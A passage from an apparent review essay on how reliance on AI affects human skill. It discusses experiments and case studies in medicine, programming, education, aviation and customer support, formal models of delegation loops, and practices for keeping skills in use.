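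The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could wear off once the AI is gone. If it wore off within the first twenty or thirty examinations, an average over the whole final period would barely show it. The studies also counted different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any real loss was probably among the smaller ones, and the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm.

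Commentaries give a distorted picture of this research. The decline in the Polish study occurred while AI was still in use, and all 19 doctors were experienced, but *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as a decline after doctors stopped using AI, especially among the less experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis published in October, counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies had both appeared before its final search in August. Sánchez's conclusion that the Polish study is an early signal and does not establish a lasting loss still seems fair.

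### Learning with an AI at hand

The evidence on never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the rest averaged 67%.

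The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This is a problem for any arrangement in which AI writes code and people check it, because the checkers need to be good at finding errors.

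Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
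| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

This table is weak evidence for how people should use AI, because the groups are tiny (the 86% comes from two people) and participants chose how to use the assistant. Curious or capable programmers may ask more questions and would have scored well anyway. People who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI, so the assistant had no visible effect on their learning.

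The quiz came right after the tasks and had no code-writing questions, so it measured fresh knowledge of a library more than the ability to build software with it. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because users of an agent don't have to work out what to ask.

In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording and used the recordings to check. Employers who want to know what their staff can do alone will also find it hard to keep them from using AI.

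Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own outlet, one group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only the usual materials. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper, reports that during practice pupils did 48% better with the chatbot and 127% better with the tutor. When they later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely removed this loss.

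This experiment is the best evidence that the kind of use matters, because pupils were assigned to the two versions at random. It also shows that performance with AI can be a misleading measure of skill. The tutor more than doubled results during practice, yet its users did no better on their own than pupils who had practised without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, users of the plain chatbot often copied its answers even when they were wrong, and their impression of how much they had learned did not match their results.

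(The 17% here is a relative difference between grades, whereas Shen and Tamkin's gap was 17 percentage points. The two effects are not the same size.)

### Ten minutes of help

The pupils and programmers were learning something new, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a total of 1,222 adults doing things they could already do. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, some with an AI in a sidebar that gave the answer on request. After 10 to 15 minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone had three final questions to work on alone. They could skip any question without penalty.

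| Last three questions | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could pass by asking it for the answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough that it could be due to chance. The reading experiment, which screened people in the same way, still found clear differences in both measures.

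This probably isn't deskilling, since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. By the last questions, people without AI had worked through eleven or twelve problems by hand and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they were better warmed up. People who had just lost access to the AI may also have been irritated, and they had little reason to persist because the pay was the same whatever they answered. Liu and colleagues offer a more worrying explanation, that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. If so, each use of AI would make the next one more tempting. Their results are consistent with this idea, but they didn't test it directly.

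As with the programmers, the result varied with how people used AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost exactly the same share as people without AI. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were just worse at fractions, though they may have been less interested from the start.

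### After years of automation

Nobody has run a randomised experiment on how using AI affects people's skills over several years. The closest evidence comes from people who had relied on older automation for a long time.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised them. They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

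Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their feel for the controls and their ability to diagnose a fault. For these pilots, the prediction about thinking held up much better than the one about physical skill. Perhaps physical skills learned thoroughly enough survive years of neglect, while pilots have to keep track of where they are and what comes next during each flight. But Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots and had no record of how well those pilots had flown before they got used to automation. All 16 had learned to fly by hand, so we can infer little from the result about people who never did.

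Office workers can lose knowledge in a similar way. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using its software for fixed-asset accounting, which covers long-lived property such as equipment. The accountants discovered that they no longer knew how to do parts of the work and had to relearn them. The software was ordinary rule-based automation, not today's AI. The case is useful because the staff had to do the job without the software, rather than guess in a survey whether they could. However, the researchers studied only one company and did not measure what the accountants knew before.

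The longest close study of AI in a workplace is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42 people for a year at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The group included cancer doctors, physicists, dosimetrists (the specialists who work out how to aim the radiation) and eight administrators. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, which delighted the administrators.

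One doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Clinicians with long experience still ignored the AI in difficult cases, but newer staff sometimes trusted it in those cases too.

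The evidence for actual loss of skill is thin, however. Ehsan and colleagues relied mainly on interviews, workshops and observation. In their only unaided test, an informal one, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. It took them longer than it used to, but there was no timed result from a year earlier for comparison. The workshops also discussed skill loss, which may have encouraged people to notice it in themselves. Still, the study found that staff were considering fewer alternatives, which a detection rate would miss. No plan had got worse as a result, so the hospital's figures would not have revealed the change.

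### Gains that outlast the AI

Using AI can also leave people more skilled than they were. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company as it introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats. Workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced gained the most. During occasional outages, workers who had been using the AI still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced. The advantage was larger for people who had used the AI longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

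The last detail suggests that following an AI doesn't always weaken skill, probably because of how this job worked. The AI had been trained on the company's own chats and tended to suggest what the best workers would have written. Much like apprentices, workers saw these examples all day, decided each time whether to send them, and found out within a minute whether the customer was satisfied. By contrast, a programmer who pastes in a finished solution to get a task over with sees only one example and may not read it.

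This evidence has limits too. Outages are short and unannounced, so they make a decent natural test, but chat speed is only one part of the job. Workers also improve with experience, which is hard to separate completely from what they learned from the AI.

In other studies, the gain often disappeared when people stopped using the AI. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better posts and performance reviews with AI but did not carry the improvement over to later tasks. They also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, who compare the AI to an exoskeleton, in which consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not without it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed the same pattern, finding more polyps while the software was on but having no clear advantage afterwards. These people had not lost any skill, but an employer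 who judged their skill by their assisted results would badly overestimate what they could do in an outage.

### Where loss shows up

The clearest losses are in knowledge and reasoning, such as debugging, solving a mathematics problem or predicting what an aircraft will do next. Physical control seems to decline less, at least among pilots who once learned it thoroughly. Colonoscopy falls in between, because spotting a polyp depends on attention as well as knowledge, and attention might drop on days without AI even if the underlying ability hasn't.

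Learners seem to be at greater risk than experts. The pupils and the programmers both learned less with AI in randomised experiments, while the evidence of loss among experienced professionals comes from interviews, a single case or comparisons that other changes could explain. This difference may partly reflect what is easy to study. Researchers can keep a class of pupils away from AI for a few weeks, but few hospitals would keep half their doctors away from it for five years.

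Asking AI for finished answers looks worse for skill than asking for hints or explanations. The main evidence is the Turkish experiment, because in the other studies people chose how to use the AI. Hints may not always be better, though, and the customer-support workers show that following suggestions isn't always bad. The common factor may be whether people still have to think about the problem and find out whether they were right, but no study has tested this across different kinds of work.

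The short experiments can't show how large the problem will become. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might disappear by the next morning or build up over several years of daily use. Shen and Tamkin's programmers might have caught up with an hour of practice. Anyone planning for AI failures needs to know how quickly people can relearn a skill, because a week of relearning is acceptable for someone who closes accounts once a month but not for a pilot in the cockpit. Most of the AI in these studies was also much less capable than the agents people use in late 2026, and it left people with more of the work.

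Measuring how delegation to AI affects human skill over time would take an experiment that randomly assigns people in real jobs to different ways of using AI, including a group that works mostly without it, and tests everyone unaided every few months for several years. It would also have to track newcomers and veterans separately, because a department's average skill could hold steady for a decade while the people who learned the work by hand gradually retire.

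## When a division of labour holds and when it slides

A dosimetrist who tries an AI planning tool and likes its plans will probably use it more often. She then draws up fewer plans by hand and slowly gets worse at it. The next time she compares her plan with the AI's, hers is further behind than before, although the software hasn't changed, so she hands over a little more of the work. After a few years she may delegate nearly everything without anyone having decided that she should.

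This loop depends on people relying more on whatever has performed better and losing skills they don't practise. It can also run in the opposite direction, when someone who does most of the work keeps improving, finds the AI less useful and delegates less. In 2026 several research teams worked out mathematically where each process could end. Their models show which conditions would keep a division of labour in place. They can't prove that a particular hospital is in such a loop, but they show what somebody would have to measure to find out.

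### Two possible endings

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks. The person has a skill θ between 0 and 1, and the AI has a skill θₐ on the same scale, where 1 is the best possible performance. The delegation level *p* is the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. The loss on a task is (1 − skill)², so a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and a skill of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01.

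The person's skill changes according to

dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ].

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which is faster when people do more of the tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The second is forgetting, which is faster when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end.

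Delegation changes according to

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

The square brackets compare the person's loss with the AI's. Delegation rises when the person does worse than the AI and falls when the AI does worse. κ sets how quickly people adjust. They look only at current results and never consider how delegating will affect their skill.

Suppose first that somebody fixes *p*, as in a stable allocation. The second equation then no longer applies, and skill settles at

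(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*),

whatever it was at the start. There is only one ending, so a bad first year does no permanent damage. But a fixed division can still leave people with little skill. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates 80% of the tasks ends up at 0.11.

If delegation follows performance instead, there are two stable outcomes. The person either has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each.

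For example, suppose an AI has a skill of 0.5, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the values Huang and Vishnoi use for most of their illustrations. Anna and Ben both start with a skill of 0.4, but Anna begins by delegating 20% of her tasks and Ben 30%. Solving the equations step by step shows that an early progress report would find both of them improving. Anna overtakes the AI after a while and eventually does everything herself. Ben's skill rises at first to about 0.43, but his delegation rises faster. He never catches up with the AI and ends up delegating everything.

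If the AI's skill is 0.7 instead, Anna ends up like Ben, even from the same starting point. Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI improves, the range of starting points that lead to low skill grows, and that any starting point short of the extremes will lead to low skill if the AI is skilled enough.

They also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI does better with it at first, but eventually does worse than if they had never used it. The switch comes no later than when the same person, practising alone, would have reached the AI's level. In their simulations, a better AI can delay the switch a great deal, because the person practising alone needs longer to catch up. A company that tests an AI tool for six months could therefore see only gains, and the better the tool, the less the company would learn from the test about the long run.

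In the low-skill ending, people who delegate everything still have some skill if they learn from the AI's work, as the customer-support workers seem to have done. If an AI with a skill of 0.9 taught people as strongly as disuse made them forget, their skill would end up at 0.45. Both endings still occur in the simulations after this change and several others, such as splitting skill into two parts or letting the AI improve over time.

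### What a cap on delegation would do

The formal argument for capping delegation is that a limit on *p* breaks the loop, because delegation can't rise past the limit however low a person's skill falls or however good the AI looks. Huang and Vishnoi study milder measures, such as making people quicker to drop the AI after poor results or adding a cost to each use. They don't analyse a hard cap, so the figures below are new calculations from their equations.

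Take Δ = 2 again and suppose people always delegate 30% of their tasks. Their skill settles near 0.54. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the average loss is

0.7 × 0.46² + 0.3 × 0.5² ≈ 0.22,

compared with 0.25 under full delegation. The cap wins by a little. But if the AI's skill is 0.9, the cap leads to a loss of about 0.15, against 0.01 for delegating everything.

| AI skill | Loss with 30% delegated | Loss with everything delegated | Share below which a fixed limit beats full delegation |
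|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 5% |

The last column follows from the rule that giving AI a fixed share of the work beats full delegation only if it leaves people better at the task than the AI. As the AI improves, its permitted share has to shrink until it is allowed to do almost none of the work.

An upper limit works somewhat better than a fixed quota. If people *may* delegate up to 30% of the work to an AI with a skill of 0.5, their own skill eventually passes 0.5. They then choose to delegate less and go on to reach full skill, so the limit could be removed after a few years without causing a slide. With an AI at 0.9, they would stay at the limit for good, and removing it would restart the slide.

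These results depend on the generous assumption that anyone who practises long enough without AI becomes perfect, so the person who never uses AI always performs best in the end, however good the AI is. If practice could raise people's skill only to 0.9, delegating 30% of the work would leave them at about 0.48. Even with the AI whose skill is 0.5, capping delegation at 30% would then do slightly worse than delegating everything. Real experts have limits, and AI now exceeds them in many tasks, as it did for most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study.

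Where AI is better than a practised expert, a cap can only be justified by something the loss formula leaves out, mainly the need for a fallback. Suppose the AI with a skill of 0.9 sometimes fails completely and the person has to step in. After years of full delegation, they have no skill left, so each failure causes the maximum loss of 1. Even so, the AI would have to fail on about 15% of tasks before a 30% cap gave a lower average loss than full delegation. If losses during a failure counted ten times as much, the threshold would drop to about 1.5%, so a cap makes most sense where failures are very harmful.

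### Losing skill on purpose

Anna and Ben don't look ahead, but *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that even a well-informed manager may not avoid the problem. In its model, a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill, and chooses the amount of use that gives the best total result over time, may still end up with lower output than before.

If *S* is the worker's skill and *u* is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, output is

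(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*.

The first part is what the worker produces without help. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β measures how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. A template-based report has a high α and a low β, because a new employee gets nearly as much from the AI as a partner in the firm does. Advice on a client's strategy has a low α and a high β. The γ term reflects diminishing returns, since people hand over the easiest tasks first.

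Skill changes according to

d*S*/d*t* = κ*S̄*(1 − *u*) − κ*S*,

where *S̄* is the worker's potential and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. (This κ has nothing to do with the one in the previous model.) Skill moves towards *S̄*(1 − *u*), so a worker who uses AI half the time ends up at half their potential.

The decision-maker discounts future output at a rate δ. When β = 1, the best choice, as long as it falls between 0 and 1, is

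*u* = [α − κ*S̄*/(κ + δ)] / 2γ.

Let α, β, γ and *S̄* all equal 1, let κ be 0.3 per year, and let δ be 0.1, which means valuing output about 10% less for each year of delay. The fraction in the formula is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so *u* = 0.25/2 = 12.5%. A fully skilled worker without AI produces 1. Output jumps to about 1.11 when the AI arrives, then falls and settles near 0.98 as skill declines from 1 to 0.875.

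However, output stays above its old level for almost seven years, and discounting gives these early gains more weight than the later losses. Total discounted output is 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, so adopting the AI is rational. Caosun and Aral call the permanent shortfall "steady-state loss". With the other values unchanged, it occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. If α is lower, the AI isn't worth using, and if it is higher, the AI raises output permanently.

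A deployment is an "augmentation trap", in the title's sense, only if it leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. Steady-state loss alone is not enough. Workers who choose their own level of AI use can't fall into the trap in this model, because they could always have chosen none. The trap requires somebody else to decide, such as a manager who cares less about the distant future or who ignores the value that skill has for the worker outside this job.

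In the example, suppose the manager picks 12.5% but the worker discounts the future at only 3% a year. The worker's total is then about 33.2 with AI and 33.3 without it. This is a trap by definition, but the loss is less than half a percent, and Caosun and Aral say that the long-run shortfall is typically small. In another of their examples, the differences are larger. A manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at about 0.75 instead of 0.86.

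The more serious result is that a team can split permanently, depending on β. If β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from the AI than unskilled ones. Workers who lose skill then find the AI less useful, use it less and recover, so everyone with the same potential ends up at the same level. If β is below 1, the least skilled gain the most, use the AI most heavily and so learn least. When this effect is strong enough, the team splits. In one example with a potential of 5, workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. A company that gives everyone the same tool and rules could therefore end up with a few excellent senior workers and nobody to replace them.

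This suggests a rough test of whether a division of labour will hold, based on who relies on the AI most. If experienced staff rely on it more than juniors do, their expertise probably makes it more productive. Caosun and Aral cite research by Sarkar in which experienced developers accepted more suggestions from coding agents, while less experienced developers accepted more from autocompletion. That is mildly encouraging for work with agents, but heavy use by experts could also mean that they have stopped checking the output. Caosun and Aral warn that β can fall over time as people get used to a tool and engage with it less.

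### When a better AI lowers output

People can also respond to a better AI by trying less hard, which takes effect at once, before any skill has faded. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to make based on their skill and the AI's help. If skill is fixed and the AI always works, more help never reduces output. More help can reduce output if skill depends on past effort, for much the same reason as in the other models, or if the AI is unreliable, even when skill stays the same.

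In an invented example, a worker's effort and the AI's contribution add up to a total input *x*, which produces an output of *x* − *x*²/2. Each unit of effort reduces the worker's payoff by 0.2. The AI works 90% of the time and otherwise contributes nothing, and the worker has to choose an effort level before knowing whether the AI will work.

| AI's contribution when it works | Effort | Output when the AI works | Output when it fails | Average output |
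|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.80 | – | – | 0.480 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.487 | 0.343 | 0.473 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.493 | 0.077 | 0.451 |

The AI gets more capable from row to row but no more reliable. As its capability rises, the worker relaxes, output barely improves when nothing fails, and a failure does much more damage.

The result holds only if returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate, as they do in this formula. It isn't obviously bad for the worker, who saves nearly all the effort while average output falls by 6%. But when the output is a diagnosis, the failures harm the patient rather than the worker who saved the effort.

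### Whether people can go back

In most of these models, it is harder for an organisation to return to the old arrangement than to adopt full automation. Trying full automation first and going back if it disappoints is a sensible plan only if the two moves are about equally easy.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, October 2026) describes a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI, and tends to copy people who are doing better. Skill grows in those who work alone and erodes in those who use AI. AI-assisted work also loses some of its value as more people use AI, because their results become more alike.

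The simplest version treats everyone as having average skill. If a fully skilled person working alone earns 1, adoption spreads in this version when the benefit of AI passes about 0.93, but people return to working alone only if the benefit falls below about 0.33. Between those values, the population stays in whichever state it is already in. An AI price increase that would have stopped people from adopting AI at the start may therefore change nothing once they depend on it.

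Tracking each person's skill separately weakens the lock-in. When skills change about as fast as people change their minds about AI, the range in which both states can persist shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who still work without AI remain skilled, so others always have somebody worth copying. But the population tends to separate into experts and people who can do little without AI, an inequality that an average would hide. Frigerio and colleagues also found that more varied AI output makes it harder to return to working without AI. In one comparison, the threshold for going back fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while the threshold for adoption barely changed.

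A month later, Lambiotte (2026) used a similar model to study what determines each threshold in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. If people change their behaviour only by copying each other, experts adopt AI only when they would earn more with it, however quickly skills erode. Returning is harder because people who give up AI have little skill and earn little at first, so they may go back to AI before their skill recovers. With the model's standard settings, enough people copy them only if the benefit of AI is below 0.32.

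Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting doesn't affect it. Faster forgetting does make it easier for a population to tip into dependence in the first place. An organisation that wants to keep the option of going back should therefore give at least as much attention to retraining as to slowing the loss of skill.

Lambiotte also raised the benefit of AI temporarily, from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might do. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, every simulated population returned to its old habits, but when it lasted 17, none did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the critical period is about four months, which is shorter than many pilot projects. The exact number means little because it depends on invented settings, but such a sharp change is a good reason not to assume that a trial can always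 be undone.

Adoption and average skill together were not enough to predict the outcome. Among populations where 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6, some returned to independent work and others ended up with everyone using AI. The outcome depended on who had the skill, because a given amount counted about three times as much towards a return if it belonged to someone who still worked without AI.

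These two models fit freelancers or students better than the staff of a hospital, where a manager can simply order people to stop using AI. The obstacle is then the time it takes to relearn, and on this the models disagree. In Caosun and Aral's example, people who stop using AI regain half of what they lost in about 2.3 years. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, call the loss almost irreversible, because in their model people need some remaining skill in order to learn:

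d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*,

where *H* is skill, *D* is delegation, α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε = 0.01 is a small ability to learn from scratch. Park and colleagues put the recovery time at roughly 1/(αε), which would be over 300 years at a learning rate of 0.3 per year. Solving their equation with delegation at zero gives a much shorter time, about 15 years to get from no skill to half. That is still more than six times as long as in Caosun and Aral's model at the same rate. The whole difference comes from the assumed shape of the learning curve, and neither team fitted that shape to people relearning a skill they had lost to AI.

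### What has been measured

In all the models, performance-driven reliance can lead to two very different outcomes. The numbers vary much more from model to model, because most are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting and adjustment of reliance (Huang and Vishnoi) | Δ = 2, κ = 3 | Assumed |
| Learning and forgetting (Caosun and Aral) | 0.3 per year in most examples | Assumed |
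| AI's contribution, α and β (Caosun and Aral) | Various | Assumed; nobody can observe them directly |
| Half-life of unused skill (Frigerio and colleagues) | Weeks to months | Taken from earlier research on skill decay |
| Persistence of AI use (Frigerio and colleagues) | Various | Assumed, but records of use could supply it |
| Learning and forgetting (Lambiotte) | One fifth of the rate at which people reconsider | Assumed |
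| Forgetting in four fields (Park and colleagues) | 0.047 per session to 0.002 per month | Fitted to one result in each field |

Park and colleagues come closest to using real data, but their estimates are weak. A model with one adjustable number can always match one result. For colonoscopy, they treated the whole decline in the Polish study as a loss of skill, although a change in patients could explain much of it. For pilots, they treated the share who failed a test as an equal loss of skill, assuming that nearly all would once have passed. Taken at face value, their rates imply that full delegation would halve a doctor's skill in about eight months and a pilot's in about 29 years.

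They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but nearly all of those scores come from before students had chatbots, and schools changed in many other ways over that period. The fit is therefore poor support for their most striking prediction, that skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human ability. That threshold comes from simulations, in which average skill drops from 0.59 to 0.16 as AI goes from 85% to 90%. GPT-4 had already passed 85% in March 2023 by their measure, which is based on benchmark scores.

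These models are too uncertain for anyone to responsibly choose a quota for work done without AI. In Park and colleagues' simulations, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than having no such rule, but that is a relative gain and could still leave people with little skill. The same 20% would leave a worker at a fifth of their potential in Caosun and Aral's equation, and at 0.11 in Huang and Vishnoi's with Δ = 2.

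Even the first half of the loop is uncertain, because people don't always rely on AI according to how well it performs. The radiologists in the X-ray study gave the AI too little weight, while many of the Turkish pupils copied their AI's mistakes. Reliance may depend as much on habit, deadlines and an employer's instructions as on results.

Huang and Vishnoi propose a test of the whole mechanism. Researchers would record what share of comparable tasks each person delegates, measure the AI's performance alone, and regularly give people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The choice must be random because people who pick their own tasks may keep the easy ones. After a few rounds, the researchers could estimate Δ and κ and predict who will slide. It would be evidence against the theory if people on opposite sides of the predicted boundary didn't diverge, or if early reliance made no difference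 to later skill among people who started out equally good. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have tried the procedure only on made-up data.

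## Keeping skill in use: practice, staged access and training

A cap on delegation leaves people with some of the work, but it doesn't ensure that the work keeps them skilled. A radiologist who reads forty easy scans a month without AI complies with the cap but may still be unprepared for a hard one. Whoever sets the cap also has to decide which cases people practise on, who checks the results, and how much decline in service to accept while they practise.

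### Regular work without AI

The most direct way to keep skills in use is to do part of the real work without AI, perhaps one day a week. This mainly guards against deskilling, because it assumes people already know how to do the job. Airlines have the longest experience with this, since autopilots raised the same problem decades ago.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that pilots who use the autopilot continuously may become slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA suggested practising manual flying during periods of low workload. The European regulator EASA (2013) noted that airline policies in Europe varied widely. Some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while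 others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

Hospitals that want to require a minimum number of procedures without AI can't copy a tested number from aviation, though doctors sometimes cite it as a precedent. In May 2017, the FAA asked airlines to encourage manual flying but told them to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them (Werfelman, 2017). It wanted captains to judge when conditions were suitable. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) incorrectly state that the FAA requires a minimum number of hours of manual flying. They surveyed 118 specialists in lung procedures, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI.

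Encouragement alone may not be enough. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), advice from the regional air safety group RASG-PA, cites an industry survey in which a significant number of pilots reported weaker manual skills and dependence on automation.

The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Doctors in both the Polish and the Japanese colonoscopy studies kept doing some examinations without AI. Their unaided detection rate fell in Poland and held steady in Japan, so AI-free sessions may help preserve skill but don't guarantee it. Patients in these sessions also miss out on whatever the software would have found.

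### Committing to an answer first

People can also practise on cases where they do use AI, if they decide before they see its answer. Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Dan West of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia call this "commit, then compare" in *No Struggle, No Mastery*, a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA. In an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*, Desai gave the example of a clinical pathway, a hospital's standard protocol for a condition. Before the pneumonia pathway shows its recommended antibiotic, the trainee would have to name the two bacteria they are most worried about and choose a drug.

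The patient still gets the recommended antibiotic, and the exercise takes only a little time. It is meant mainly to prevent never-skilling, but it should also help experienced doctors maintain their reasoning. It doesn't help with manual skills, such as steering the camera in a colonoscopy.

Desai says there is no evidence yet that this is the best way to teach. Committing first probably reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, since clinicians in the diagnostic trial described earlier did about as well whether they or the AI went first. But the trial didn't measure what either group learned.

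A stronger reason for people to commit to an answer before seeing AI advice is that the advice can stop them from noticing what they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) describes experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which people could answer a question or say "I don't know". In one experiment, people said "I don't know" in 35% of responses without AI, but in only 1% when AI advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that offered no reward for accuracy, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and were far more confident. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect may be smaller with a more accurate AI.

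People can also pick up the AI's mistakes when they compare answers with it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which medical students given misleading AI explanations were less accurate than students given no explanation. Where a biopsy or lab result will eventually settle the question, trainees should compare their answer with that as well.

Trainees in a hurry may type anything to get to the recommendation, so somebody has to read their first answers. Those answers also give a running record of how well each person does without AI.

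### Unaided cases before access

A hospital can withhold the AI until a trainee has handled a minimum number of cases alone. Desai suggests something similar for working out which vaccinations a child is due. Residents would first show they can do this themselves, and the computer would then do it for them.

One number for everyone is easy to administer but crude. Tsim and colleagues would decide task by task when someone may use AI. A second-year medical student on their first day in an emergency department would have to list the possible causes of a patient's chest pain without AI, guided by an experienced doctor. A senior resident who has seen hundreds of such patients could use AI for the same list, but might still have to work without it on an unfamiliar problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even senior doctors can be near-beginners with a condition they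 rarely see.

Tsim and colleagues want to teach learners to do much of this sorting themselves, with teachers correcting them. That looks optimistic given a study they cite, in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with virtual patients. A test would be a better condition for access than self-assessment or a count of cases, because some people learn more from twenty cases than others do from fifty.

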